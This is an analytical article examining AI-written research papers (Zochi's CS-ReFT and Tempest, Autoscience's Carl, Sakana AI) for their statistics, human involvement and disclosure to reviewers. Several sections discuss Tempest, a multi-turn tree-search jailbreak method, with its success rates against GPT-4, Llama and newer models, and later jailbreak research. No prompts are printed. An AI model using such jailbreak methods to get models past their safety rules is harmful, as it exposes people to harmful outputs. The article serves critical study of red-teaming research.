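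An overall score can hide large differences between tasks. When Wu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model, LoReFT beat LoRA on eight sets of common-sense questions, averaging 80.2 per cent against 74.7. On four sets of arithmetic problems, it averaged 42.6 against LoRA's 46.9. The arithmetic sets were public, and arithmetic was a known weakness of this kind of edit, so they would have been an obvious place to look for an improvement.

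The paper also has no ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. An ablation could keep all four edits permanently on, or replace them with a single edit of rank 16. If the win rate stayed near 94 per cent, neither the router nor the separation into skills would explain it. The extra capacity in the edits is probably not the whole explanation. When Wu and colleagues halved the rank of LoReFT, its win rate fell by only 1.5 points, to 84.12 per cent, and CS-ReFT's stated parameter count is only two and a half times LoReFT's.

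Ablations are routine in papers of this kind. In *Zochi Achieves Main Conference Acceptance at ACL 2025*, Intology lists them among the tasks its system does on its own, but this describes a later version of Zochi than the one that wrote the workshop papers.

The experiment gives some evidence that CS-ReFT makes Llama-2-7B better at following instructions, but no evidence about the paper's main claim, that CS-ReFT reduces interference.

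### The reviews

Three reviewers scored the paper for the SCOPE workshop, but accounts of their scores differ. In the thread *AI-authored papers* on a forum about peer review, a user named river gives them as 7, 6 and 7, an average of 6.7. The figures attributed to Intology are 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.3. Sakana AI's workshop paper, which a reply in the same thread mentions, also received 6, 7 and 6, so somebody may have confused the two papers. Either average would be slightly above the acceptance threshold on the ten-point scale common at machine learning conferences.

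According to river, the reviewers called the method "a clever idea" and praised its effectiveness and simplicity. The praise is fair for the idea itself. The post quotes no criticism, so it is unclear whether any reviewer asked about the size of the router, the overlap between subspaces or the missing tests. If one did, the paper doesn't reflect it. Zhou posted a third version on 26 April 2025, during the conference, with the same router, parameter figure and single table of results.

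An automated review of Zhou's second version on the site CSPaper was less favorable than the human reviews. It gave the paper 3 for presentation and 2 each for soundness and contribution. On the four-point scale that some large conferences use for these categories, 3 means good and 2 means fair.

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the 93.94 per cent win rate, and Intology doesn't appear to have publicly addressed the parameter count or the overlap. Repeating the experiment would not take much computing power. Wu and colleagues trained a version of LoReFT on 1,000 examples in 18 minutes on a single graphics processor, and it reached a win rate of 81.91 per cent. Anyone repeating Zochi's work would mainly need the settings that the paper leaves out, which they would have to find in the code.

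## Zochi's paper at the ACL main conference

*Tempest* went further than CS-ReFT, reaching the ACL main conference after starting as the workshop paper *Siege*. It presents an automated test of whether language models keep to their safety rules during a conversation. In the paper's main results table, the test gets GPT-4 to break its rules on 97 per cent of requests, while the best rival method, given one attempt, succeeds on 46.6 per cent. Most of that gap disappears when both methods can send a similar number of messages.

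### From workshop to conference

The first public version, Zhou's *Siege*, appeared in March 2025. ICLR's website lists the workshop paper in the BuildingTrust programme under its later name, *TEMPEST*, with Zhou and Arel as authors. The workshop's reviewers reportedly gave it two scores of 7, slightly above the scores for CS-ReFT.

Intology announced the ACL acceptance in May 2025. The workshop and conference reviews probably overlapped. The 8,360 submissions counted in ACL's *Proceedings of the Conference* (2025) came from the review rounds of December 2024 and February 2025, so the conference version was most likely already under review when Zhou posted *Siege*. If so, the conference version can hardly have benefited from the workshop's reviews.

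According to Intology, the meta-review score of 4 placed *Tempest* in the top 8.2 per cent of all submissions. That would be about 690 papers, so the score would put *Tempest* in roughly the top 40 per cent of the 1,699 papers in the main programme, which is good but not exceptional. Intology doesn't explain where the percentile comes from, and the programme chairs' account of the review process doesn't include a distribution of scores.

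The evidence for the acceptance is the company's announcement. Readers can check it independently in the ACL Anthology, the association's public archive of its proceedings, but a listing there would not confirm the score. The reviews don't appear to be public, so nobody outside the process can tell which weaknesses the reviewers noticed. Joanne's forum post, *First AI Author at ACL 2025 Main Conference*, quotes a sentence of praise supposedly from the meta-review but gives no source.

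In a footnote on the first page of *Tempest*, Zhou and Arel (2025) take responsibility for the work but write that "the main intellectual contribution was conducted by an AI system". The acknowledgements name the system as Zochi. These statements don't show what the reviewers knew, since authors normally leave acknowledgements out of the anonymous version submitted for review.

### The comparison at equal cost

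The test requests come from JailbreakBench, a public collection of 100 requests that a safe model should refuse. The success rate is the share of these requests for which a method gets the model to break its rules. A query is one message to the model being tested.

The strongest competing method in the paper is GOAT, from Meta. Its 46.6 per cent success rate against GPT-4 comes from a single conversation per request, which the table counts as six queries. Tempest also used one "attempt" per request, but this took 48.2 queries on average. The table also gives GOAT's result for ten conversations, or 60 queries.

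| Model under test | GOAT, 6 queries | GOAT, 60 queries | Tempest | Tempest's average queries | Tempest's lead over GOAT at 60 queries | 95% range for that lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.7% | 91.6% | 100% | 44.0 | 8.4 points | 3 to 15 |
| GPT-4 | 46.6% | 87.9% | 97% | 48.2 | 9.1 points | 2 to 17 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.0% | 91.0% | 92% | 51.8 | 1.0 point | −7 to 9 |

So the lead on GPT-4 shrinks from about 50 points to about 9. The last column, which is not in the paper, estimates how far chance in the choice of requests could move the result. For GPT-4, the standard error of the lead is

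√(0.97 × 0.03/100 + 0.879 × 0.121/100) ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 points, and 1.96 times that on either side of 9.1 gives a range of about 2 to 16. This formula works badly for rates near 100 per cent, so the table uses a more careful one (Newcombe's), which gives 2 to 17. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3 per cent of the time. Both methods faced the same requests, so a comparison request by request would be more precise, but it needs individual results that the paper doesn't print.

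Tempest was probably better than GOAT on the two OpenAI models, though the margin could be small. The paper gives no reason to think it was better on Llama.

*MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of this kind, makes the general point that a higher success rate may come simply from a larger search budget.

Even the comparison at 60 queries favours Tempest, because 60 is a fixed budget, while Tempest's 48.2 is an average over successful attacks only. After one conversation, GOAT has failed on 53.4 per cent of the requests. If it stopped at its first success, it would need at most 1 + 9 × 0.534 = 5.8 conversations per request on average, or about 35 queries. The paper's claim that Tempest needs fewer queries than its rivals holds only if the rivals continue after they have succeeded.

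### Where the rival's figures came from

*Tempest* describes using the same limit on conversation length and the same language model to conduct the attacks for all the multi-turn methods, but its figures seem inconsistent with that description.

GOAT's results on the two OpenAI models probably come from an earlier paper, *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (2024), in which Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues tested their method on the same 100 requests. They reported 88 per cent against GPT-4 Turbo in ten attempts, which matches 87.9 after rounding. One run over 100 requests can only produce whole percentages, and all three of Tempest's results are whole numbers. These GOAT results are not, so they must be averages over several runs or values somebody read off a chart.

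If they do, the conditions differed. Pavlova and colleagues used an in-house model to conduct the conversations and Llama 3 70B to judge the answers, whereas *Tempest* names a different model for the conversations and GPT-4 for the judging. Pavlova and colleagues also capped each conversation at five messages. Ten conversations would then take at most 50 queries, almost the same as Tempest's average on GPT-4.

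The Llama models that Pavlova and colleagues tested were all smaller than Llama-3.1-70B, and every rival result for Llama-3.1-70B in *Tempest* is a whole number. Zochi seems to have run those experiments itself. They are probably the only results in the table for which all the methods were tested under the same conditions, and the lead over GOAT there is one point.

### Two versions of the results

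The results table changed between *Siege* and *Tempest* in ways that are hard to explain.

| Tempest's result | In *Siege* | In *Tempest* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, success | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, queries | 44.4 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4, success | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-4, queries | 84.2 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, success | 97% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, queries | 51.8 | 51.8 |

The success rate on GPT-4 stayed the same while the number of queries fell by more than 40 per cent. On Llama, the success rate fell while the number of queries stayed the same to the first decimal. Intology's account of an improved design would lead a reader to expect all of these numbers to change. The two query counts for GPT-4 contain the same digits in a different order, so one of them may be a typing error. At 84.2 queries, Tempest would have used more than GOAT's 60, although the abstract of *Siege* already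 claimed that it used fewer.

*Siege* and *Tempest* report the same 12 results for the rival methods. Yet Zhou describes the judge in *Siege* as an open-source model, and *Tempest* uses GPT-4. A different judge would almost certainly have changed at least one of the figures, so the two descriptions of the judge can't both be right for all 12.

### Requests, judge and definition of success

A second table compares Tempest with methods that send a single message instead of holding a conversation. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the single-message methods score 33, 36 and 59 per cent, while Tempest scores 97 per cent. The table marks the three lower scores with an asterisk because they come from another benchmark, HarmBench, which uses a different set of harmful requests. The gap therefore reflects both the quality of the methods and the difficulty of the requests.

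The text then misreports this table, giving the best rival, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, 36 per cent "even with transfer learning techniques". In the table, 36 per cent is the result without transfer and 59 per cent is the result with it, so the mistake makes the rival look 23 points weaker. Intology reports several rounds of internal review and careful checks of all the results and code before submission, but the error is still in the public text.

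*Tempest* also defines success in two ways. The first requires the judge to give at least one of the model's answers the maximum harm score, 10 out of 10. The second also counts a conversation as a success if its answers' scores add up to more than a threshold, which the paper doesn't specify, so several mildly harmful answers could be enough. The paper doesn't make clear which definition the 97 per cent figure is based on.

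Either way, the result depends on a language model's judgement, and in the GPT-4 experiment a version of GPT-4 judged GPT-4's own answers. The paper doesn't report checking the judge against human readers. If the same judge scored every method, its errors might matter little to the comparison, since they would affect all the methods. If GOAT's figures came from a different judge, such errors could account for part of the nine points.

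The models were also old by the time of the conference. OpenAI had released GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in 2023, and Llama 3.1 was a year old. In the paper's section on limitations, Zhou and Arel note that they tested only English text, that the method uses more computing power than single-message attacks, that a scale from 0 to 10 is crude, and that future defences might defeat the method. They don't mention the age of the models, the small number of requests, the reliability of the judge or the unequal budgets.

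### Later tests

Unlike CS-ReFT, *Tempest* has been tested independently. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) adapted the public code and ran it against ten newer models in December 2025, using the same 100 requests. The work took two weeks and cost about $2,400. Success rates ranged from 42 to 100 per cent, with six models at 96 per cent or above.

Young's results are good evidence that the software works and that its success was not limited to three ageing models. They don't confirm the original figures, because Young didn't retest those three models and used a different, very large model for the attacks. They also don't test the original comparison with GOAT, because Young didn't run any rival methods.

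The results also raise a doubt about the paper's main idea. *Tempest* argues that a model's safety weakens over a conversation. But the attack succeeded after an average of 1.0 turns against Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral, and 1.1 against Google's Gemma 3 12B. These models hardly required a conversation, and a simpler method might have worked as well. The more resistant models are a better test. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B took about 80 queries per request, and the success rate was 78 per cent. For Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the success rate fell from 97 per cent to 42 when Young tested the version that reasons before it answers.

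Young also checked the judge's reliability, which the original paper had not done. On a sample of 500 conversations, the main judge and a second safety model agreed 78.8 per cent of the time. The main judge rated 74 conversations harmful that the second model rated safe, and the reverse happened in 32. If the second model was right, the main judge overstated the success rate in the sample by 8.4 points, which is nearly all of Tempest's lead over GOAT on GPT-4. However, neither judge is a reliable standard, and Young recommends that future replications include human readers.

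The main contribution of *Tempest* is a working tool for testing models. Nine months later, a stranger could use its code on models its makers had never seen, which is more than many conference papers achieve. The idea was a modest step, since earlier methods, including two in the paper's own comparison, had already used automated conversations and tree search separately. The paper probably also improved on the best earlier result against GPT-4, by a few points rather than 50.

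The advantage in queries did not last long. In *Multi-Turn Jailbreaking of Aligned LLMs via Lexical Anchor Tree Search*, Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues (2026) reported success rates of 97 to 100 per cent on recent GPT, Claude and Llama models with about 6.4 queries on average, where other methods needed more than 20. They used different collections of requests, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those in *Tempest*. But they described high success rates as already "readily achievable" and treated the number of queries as what remained to be improved.

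## How much of the work people did

Intology claims that Zochi passed peer review "independently", and Cowan called Carl's research "end-to-end", but both companies acknowledge that people helped. The companies say the systems did most of the work, including the ideas, the code and nearly all the writing. People made several of the decisions that determined what reviewers would see.

### Autonomy by stage

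A system can be autonomous at one stage of a paper and depend on people at the next, so a single label for the whole process hides the differences between stages. Agents4Science, a conference for AI-generated research, rates four stages separately in its *Paper Submissions*. Hypothesis development, experimental design, data analysis and writing each get a letter, from A if people did more than 95 per cent of the work to D if AI did more than 95 per cent. The overall score is out of 12, which suggests 0 points for an A and 3 for a D.

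Such a scale measures how much work each side did, which can differ from how much each side influenced the result. A person might spend an afternoon formatting 40 references without changing the finding, while telling a system to drop one project and continue another takes a minute and determines which paper exists. The scale also leaves out the stages at which people were most active in these cases. By Intology's account, *Tempest* would get a D at all four stages and the full 12 points, even though people chose the field, picked the paper for submission and wrote the rebuttal.

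The table below divides the work into 12 stages. The Carl entries come from Buntz and from AI News (2025), which relayed Autoscience's account. The Zochi entries come from the acknowledgements by Zhou and by Zhou and Arel, and from Intology's announcement of the ACL acceptance. AI News published its article before Buntz reported the full-length paper, so the entries based on it under Carl's later papers cover only the short ones.

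| Stage | Carl's first paper | Carl's later papers | Zochi's workshop papers | *Tempest* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Not stated | Not stated | *Siege*: human, per Intology; CS-ReFT: not stated | Human, per Intology |
| Idea | AI, per AI News | AI, per AI News | AI, per Zhou | AI, per Zhou and Arel |
| Go or stop decisions | Human, per AI News | Human, per AI News | Not stated | AI, per Intology |
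| Code | AI, per AI News | AI, per AI News | AI, per Zhou | AI, per Intology |
| Experiments | AI, per AI News | AI, per AI News | AI, per Zhou | AI, per Intology |
| Checking | Human, per AI News | Human, per AI News | Human, per Zhou | Human, per Zhou and Arel |
| Figures | AI, per AI News | AI, per AI News | Human, per Zhou | Human, per Intology |
| Citations | Shared, per AI News | Shared, per AI News and Buntz | Not stated | Shared, per Intology |
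| Text | Shared, per AI News | AI, per AI News | Shared, per Zhou | Shared, per Zhou and Arel |
| Choice of what to submit | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Human, per Intology |
| Rebuttal | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Human, per Intology |
| Presentation | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Two of the table's entries are inferences. Intology said that people supplied the research field for *Tempest*, which should also be true of *Siege* because it was the first version of the same work. The workshop papers' acknowledgements credit Zochi with "experimentation" but don't mention who wrote the code, so that entry rests on the assumption that the word covers both writing the code and running the experiments.

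The row on presentation is blank because no source names a presenter. ICLR's website lists the workshop version of *Tempest* as a poster by Zhou and Arel, so one of them probably presented it. Intology writes that Zochi "wrote/presented" the paper, but the announcement came out two months before the ACL conference, so "presented" must refer to the written presentation.

Journalists' accounts are consistent with this, though they give few details. Scientific American reports that people verified Zochi's results and communicated with its reviewers, and Undark reports that the amount of human input varied among Carl's papers.

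### How Carl works

According to AI News, Carl works in three steps. It first reads published research, looks for promising directions and forms a hypothesis. It then writes code, runs the experiments and plots the data. Finally, it writes the paper.

People tell Carl to continue or stop at certain stages, make sure the references are correct, and format the paper for the venue. They also copy text into Carl by hand, because it sometimes uses new models that have no API through which it can call them. One example is Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes a report with references. Copying is clerical work if the person passes on the first answer in full, but a person who asks several times and passes on the best answer is choosing ideas or evidence. AI News doesn't report who wrote the questions.

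For Carl's first paper, staff also improved the language and helped write the related-work section, which compares the paper with earlier research and which reviewers rely on to judge whether an idea is new. According to Autoscience, updates to Carl made this help unnecessary for later submissions. The company told Buntz that people made only minor edits to citations and formatting in the full-length paper. That statement covers changes to the manuscript, but not stop signals, checks on the code, or the decision to turn an idea from the earlier submissions into a longer paper.

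Neither account gives the number of projects that people stopped, the stages at which they could do so, or their reasons. The accounts also don't identify the language model that produced the ideas or include the instructions that staff wrote for it. Cowan told Buntz that the company was aiming for full autonomy "without human intervention". He thought people were still better at long-horizon planning, however, and suggested combining their strategy with a language model's ability to get through a vast literature.

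### How Zochi works

Zochi starts from a research field and, according to Intology, analyses thousands of papers. A retrieval system picks out their contributions, methods, limitations and common patterns, and Zochi looks for connections between papers that might solve a known problem. It then writes the code for its method, designs the experiments and runs several trials in parallel. A separate component writes the evaluation scripts, using standard datasets that stay fixed during testing. This should prevent Zochi from raising its score by altering the test, but it could still try many methods on the same test and keep the best one. Intology says that testing a method takes hours and producing a full paper takes days.

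For *Tempest*, Intology reports that people supplied only the field, "novel jailbreaking methods". Zochi then chose attacks that run over several messages, worked out the method, wrote the code, ran all the experiments and wrote the paper.

Outsiders can check little of this. The catalogue entry *Zochi (Intology)* notes that parts of the current system are closed. It gives Zochi 3 out of 3 for autonomy because autonomous discovery is the "stated design target". That score reflects the company's goal and is not evidence of how the system worked on a particular paper.

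CS-ReFT, *Siege* and *Tempest* contain identical three-sentence accounts of who did what. The first sentence begins "The hypothesis, ideation, experimentation, and writing were all conducted by Zochi". According to the second, unnamed "human experts" carefully checked the results and code. The third reads "Humans made final edits and the diagram for the paper." The account doesn't mention the choice of field or of paper, and the version in *Tempest* doesn't mention that people wrote the rebuttal.

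The acknowledgements in Zochi's workshop papers describe the division of labour in the same words as those in *Tempest*. Yet Intology calls its latest version of Zochi a substantial advance over the ones behind the workshop papers, and claims that it needs people only while preparing the manuscript. This implies that people did more on the workshop papers, so the acknowledgements are a poor record of the work people did on any single paper.

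It is also unclear which version of Zochi wrote *Tempest*. The announcement is from May 2025, but ACL's last review round was in February, the same month that at least one ICLR workshop closed its submissions. Either Intology used the older and newer versions within weeks of each other, or it described a newer system than the one that wrote the paper ACL's reviewers read. In the second case, people may have made some of the go-or-stop decisions on *Tempest* too.

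### Stop signals

Autoscience says the "continue" and "stop" signals save computing power. According to AI News, they make Carl more efficient but don't influence the specifics of the research. That may be true of each individual paper, because a person who only says "stop" adds nothing to the projects that continue. But if the person stops the weak projects, they influence the papers as a group.

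Suppose Carl produced 20 ideas, four of them good, and a person stopped 12 of the 16 weak ones. Half of the eight remaining projects would be good, compared with a fifth of the original ideas. No human would have written any part of the papers, but the person would have done what a supervisor does when advising a student to drop an idea.

A stop signal is a research judgement if it rests on an opinion about the science, such as that the idea looks old or the early results are disappointing. Stopping a program because it has crashed or spent its budget requires no such opinion. A company could test how much its staff's opinions matter by replacing their decisions with a fixed rule, such as a limit on computing time, and comparing the resulting papers. If the papers were just as good, the staff's signals had only saved money.

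Sakana AI's project submitted its papers unedited, but its research also relied on people's choices. Although the system can run from start to finish without help, Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* reports that the team selected the most promising work at each major stage when producing the submitted papers, again for efficiency.

### Choosing what to submit

Intology says it submitted only one paper because it considered this contribution "valuable enough to warrant publication and peer review" and didn't want to overwhelm the review process. That restraint was considerate, since an AI system could easily send reviewers dozens of papers, but it also meant that people at Intology judged the paper's value before any reviewer did.

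It isn't known what else Intology had to choose from. If testing a method took six hours, Zochi could test 28 in a week, one at a time. Intology may have discarded dozens of finished papers, a few, or none. The more it discarded, the less the acceptance shows about Zochi's typical work.

The evidence of a surplus is better for Autoscience. Cowan told Buntz that the company sometimes produced more papers than its staff could read. Yet staff reportedly read every line of code and reran the experiments for the work they submitted. They can't have done this for papers they had no time to read, so a person or a program must have narrowed the papers down first. But Cowan was speaking in April, and the surplus may not have existed when the company submitted the first four papers.

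Human researchers also choose which of their papers to submit, and nobody regards this as cheating, but that choice is part of their own skill. If Zochi had ranked its papers and Intology had submitted the top one, the choice would be evidence of Zochi's skill. Intology's wording, "we deemed", suggests that people made the choice.

Checking can also select which papers get submitted. A person who finds a serious error before submission must fix it, send the paper back to the system or drop the paper, and each of these improves what the reviewers receive. Neither company has said how often its checks found a serious error, or what happened next.

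### Revising after review

Reviewers give advice in their reports, such as suggesting a missing comparison or another experiment. A system that improves a paper after reading these reports has had expert help, even if its developers don't intervene. This weakens the claim that the system worked independently, but it is no objection to the paper, since human authors get the same help.

*Tempest* extends a workshop paper, *Siege*, but the workshop and conference reviews probably overlapped, so any advice from reviewers more plausibly came from ACL's than from the workshop's. The conference version adds a comparison with single-message methods and a test of how much the search contributes. In that test, Zhou and Arel report that success on GPT-4 rose from 41 per cent with one branch to 97 per cent with five. Reviewers often ask for such additions, but Zochi may have included both from the start.

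People wrote the rebuttal without Zochi. Intology doesn't say whether they promised or reported new experiments in it, but if they did, they must have decided which ones to run.

Carl's full-length paper developed an idea from the first batch of submissions. Autoscience may have chosen that idea after seeing which submissions the workshop accepted, in which case the workshop's reviewers helped pick the topic.

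### Zhou's earlier research

*Siege* combines two subjects in which Zhou, its human author, was already an expert. While at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Zhou had published on tree search for language models and on defences against jailbreaks. The idea behind *Tempest* may therefore have come from a person.

The closer overlap is with tree search. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, proposed a method called LATS, which lets a model explore several courses of action instead of committing to one. At each step the model suggests several actions, and an outside environment, such as a website or a set of programming tests, returns a result. The model then scores the new situation. To decide which branch to extend, LATS calculates

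UCT(s) = V(s) + w√(ln N(p) / N(s))

for each situation s. V(s) is its estimated value, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited it, N(p) is the same count for the situation before it, and w sets the weight of the second term. That term is large for situations the search has rarely visited, so promising but neglected branches get a chance. After a failed attempt, the model writes down what went wrong for use in later ones.

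*Tempest* has much the same structure. It branches at every turn, gets a reply from an outside model, has a judge score the reply, and shares lessons across branches. It uses a simpler rule to choose branches, keeping those with the highest scores and making no allowance for neglected ones.

In *Siege*, Zhou credits this kind of search to Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method by Yao and colleagues for searching through a model's own reasoning steps. Zhou and colleagues had said that LATS differs from Tree of Thoughts in its scoring mainly because it scores a situation after receiving outside feedback. *Tempest* does this too, so in that respect it is closer to LATS, Zhou's earlier method, than to Tree of Thoughts. Neither *Siege* nor *Tempest* cites LATS, and the reference list of *Tempest* also omits Tree of Thoughts.

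*Tempest* overlaps less with the work on defences. In *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) add a short string to a model's input to make it refuse harmful requests. Their program repeatedly finds the jailbreak that works best against the current string, then adjusts the string to resist it. This reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4 to 6 per cent on JailbreakBench, the collection of requests that *Tempest* also uses. Both papers are about jailbreaking, but adding a defensive string has little in common with *Tempest*'s search through conversations.

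None of this proves that Zhou gave Zochi the idea. Zochi could have found LATS among the thousands of papers it analysed, or its language model could have learned about the method in training. Zochi may not have needed LATS, because combining the tree search and the automated conversations of earlier jailbreak methods was an obvious next step. The overlap is weak evidence for either origin, because it would be likely whether the idea came from Zhou or from Zochi.

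The missing citation is slightly better support for the claim that a machine wrote the text, because researchers rarely forget to cite their own closely related work. But someone who wanted to hide the overlap would also have left the citation out.

The overlap matters more for the decisions that people are known to have made. Somebody at Intology chose jailbreaking, a field where experiments take hours and a public benchmark is used to score the results. If Zhou helped choose the field or the paper, an expert's judgement informed that choice. If anybody gave Zochi a hint, a few words from someone who had built a similar method would have been enough.

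### The case that the human steps were minor

Both companies argue that people did only routine work. Autoscience expects to automate the copying once the models have APIs, and it describes the work on citations as meeting a venue's standards. Intology says people handled figures, formatting and small corrections. It says Zochi's early drafts had strong scientific content but minor writing errors of the kind human researchers make. It also argues that people should keep a role because somebody has to answer for the methods and results.

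This case is fairly convincing as far as the labour itself is concerned, since drawing a diagram doesn't produce a finding. A doctoral student, Intology's own comparison, often gets much more help, including a topic, regular advice and co-authors who rewrite whole sections.

Mistakes in *Tempest* also suggest that people edited it lightly. It credits Persuasive Adversarial Prompts, one of the rival methods, to Geiping and colleagues, but the method comes from Zeng and colleagues, whose paper is in its reference list. A jailbreak expert who had checked the manuscript line by line would probably have corrected this and the misreported result for Tree of Attacks with Pruning. These mistakes also make the "careful" checking look less thorough than Intology claims.

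The argument is weaker for some of the other steps. Correcting references is more than formatting, because reviewers would have marked Carl's paper down for thin or outdated references, a known fault of Sakana AI's first system. A rebuttal can change a reviewer's score. A supervised student's paper is still the student's work, but few supervisors would say the student produced it independently. "Supervised" describes Carl and Zochi better than "independent", and their work would still be a considerable achievement if the companies' accounts of the ideas, code and experiments are right.

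### Records that would settle it

The companies could settle most of these questions, because software can record everything it does. Google Labs describes a research agent that logs its hypotheses, experimental results and analysis to build trust in its findings. A similar log for *Tempest*, with dates and the version of Zochi, would show when the idea of a tree search first appeared and what people had typed before that. It would have to include the standing instructions staff wrote for the system, since a hint there would influence every project.

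A list of all the projects Carl began, with the reason each one ended, would help readers assess the role of the stop signals. The discarded papers would show how much people's choices improved the selection, especially if outside researchers compared them with the submitted papers without knowing which were which. Comparing each system's last draft with the submitted version would show every human edit, and publishing the reviews and the rebuttal would show the changes made during review.

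Some of this material may be commercially sensitive, and a few of the prompts for *Tempest* could help people misuse language models. An independent researcher could examine both in confidence. Neither company's public account of its papers includes a count of the projects started, stopped, finished and submitted, though such a count would reveal almost nothing about how either system works.

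## Whether the venues were told, and the dispute over consent

A conference can ask for such records before review only if it knows that an AI system did the work. ICLR didn't know this about Carl's first papers or Zochi's workshop papers. TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (19 March 2025) reported that Sakana AI had told ICLR's leaders before submitting its AI-generated papers, and that Intology and Autoscience had not. An ICLR spokesperson confirmed this.

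A company can disclose an AI system's role to the organisers before submitting, to the reviewers before they start reading, to readers in the paper itself, and to the public after acceptance. All three companies publicised their results. But people can decline to take part only if they know about the AI system before the review, and the criticism in March 2025 was mostly about that chance to decline.

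### What Autoscience and Intology disclosed

Autoscience publicised Carl's short papers after the workshops had accepted them. The reviewers had assessed four of Carl's papers without being able to tell that they were AI work. In a statement that AI News quoted, the company said that "proper attribution is necessary for transparent science" and that people should be able to tell AI work from human work.

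Knowing that an AI system wrote the papers might have changed the organisers' decision to accept them. In a footnote, Sakana AI discusses an unnamed group's submissions to the Tiny Papers track, and its description of the human help matches Carl's first paper. Sakana AI says that the reviewers on average recommended rejection, and that the organisers accepted the papers anyway because the track aims to be inclusive. Sakana AI had an interest in playing down a competitor's success, but it cites the group's own technical report and links to the reviews of two papers. Organisers who overrule reviewers to encourage beginners would presumably want to know if a paper was written by a company's software.

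The spokesperson's statement may not cover Carl's full-length paper, because Buntz reported the paper's acceptance more than five weeks after the TechCrunch article. Buntz doesn't mention whether Autoscience told the workshop.

Intology talked to the organisers of its ICLR workshops, but apparently only after they had accepted the papers. The forum user river quotes the company as saying it discussed with them whether and how to present the results. The workshop version of *Tempest* stayed in the programme, so its organisers presumably agreed. Agreement at that stage means less than agreement in advance, because the reviewers had already done their work and the organisers could refuse only by removing a paper they had just accepted.

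The company was more open with readers. All three of Zochi's papers credit the system in their acknowledgements, and *Tempest* also does so in a first-page footnote. But authors normally leave acknowledgements out of the anonymous version that reviewers see, so these notes don't show that any reviewer knew about Zochi's role.

It is also unclear whether ACL knew. Intology's announcement of the acceptance, *Zochi publishes a paper*, doesn't mention telling the conference about Zochi, and ACL's organisers don't appear to have commented publicly. Intology's staff could have told the reviewers in the rebuttal that an AI system had done the research, without naming Zochi or themselves. If *Tempest* was in the February review round, Intology probably committed it to the conference after the TechCrunch article, when the objections were already public.

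| | Sakana AI's papers | Carl's short papers | Carl's full-length paper | Zochi's workshop papers | *Tempest* at ACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company told organisers before submitting | Yes | No | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Reviewers knew | Yes, that some papers were AI-generated | No | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Published paper credits the AI system | Not published at the workshop | Not published at the workshop | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
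| Company announced the result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "no" entries in the first row are based on what ICLR's spokesperson said on behalf of the whole conference. TechCrunch doesn't quote any of the organisers who received the papers by Carl and Zochi, but neither company appears to have claimed that it told them.

### How Sakana AI asked for permission

Sakana AI ran its experiment with researchers at the University of British Columbia and the University of Oxford. The experiment used the reviewers' judgements as data, and British Columbia's institutional review board, which vets the university's research on people, approved it. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* reports that the researchers also obtained explicit permission from ICLR's leadership and the organisers of one workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB). The workshop collects negative results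 in deep learning, such as promising methods that turned out not to work.

Sakana AI and the organisers agreed on three submissions to avoid overburdening the reviewers. The company gave its system only the workshop's broad theme. When choosing the papers, its researchers checked that each paper's idea suited the workshop, its code ran and implemented the idea, and its formatting was correct.

The organisers informed the reviewers through ICBINB's *Reviewer guidelines*, which disclosed that 3 of the 43 submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. Anyone who preferred not to review such papers could email the organisers by 11 February 2025, and the organisers would reassign papers accordingly. The guidelines called it "possible, though unlikely" that a given reviewer would get one. The number of papers per reviewer isn't public, but with three papers assigned at random, the chance of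 getting at least one by the AI system would be

1 − (40/43 × 39/42 × 38/41) ≈ 0.20

or one in five.

TechCrunch says the reviewers consented, which slightly overstates what happened. They had already agreed to serve when they read the guidelines, and the organisers treated silence as agreement. Someone who skimmed the page could have reviewed an AI-generated paper without considering whether they were willing to. But the reviewers did have a choice, and the organisers could offer it without revealing which papers the system had written.

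The successful paper, *Compositional Regularization*, reported a failed attempt to find training methods that help neural networks combine what they have learned in new ways. Its average score of 6.33 was above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance and put it in about the top 45 per cent of submissions. The other two papers fell short. Sakana AI's researchers reviewed all three by the standards of ICLR's main conference and concluded that none was good enough, so TechCrunch's statement that one paper met the bar for "conference acceptance" is true only of the workshop. The researchers also found mistakes in the system's references, such as crediting the LSTM, a well-known type of neural network, to a 2016 book by Goodfellow instead of to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997.

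Everyone had agreed beforehand that Sakana AI would withdraw the papers regardless of the reviews. The researchers didn't want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had settled on standards for disclosing and evaluating it. They kept the papers off the public part of OpenReview, ICLR's reviewing website, but posted them elsewhere with their own reviews and comments. They also planned to give a talk about the experiment at the workshop, so the organisers and reviewers could expect to learn something in return for their help.

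This arrangement left Sakana AI with less evidence. Because the organisers knew that the company would withdraw the paper, they didn't carry out a meta-review and said only that they would in all likelihood have accepted it. Reviewers who knew that software had written three of the 43 papers may also have read all of them more suspiciously. Autoscience later presented Carl's meta-reviews as an advantage over Sakana AI, but Carl's papers would probably not have had any under a similar agreement.

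Asking also gave organisers the chance to refuse, which the workshops that received the papers by Carl and Zochi did not have. Ashwinee Panda, a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Maryland who was organising another ICLR workshop, wrote on X that Sakana AI had asked to run its experiment there and that the organisers had said no. Sakana AI respected the refusal and submitted only to ICBINB.

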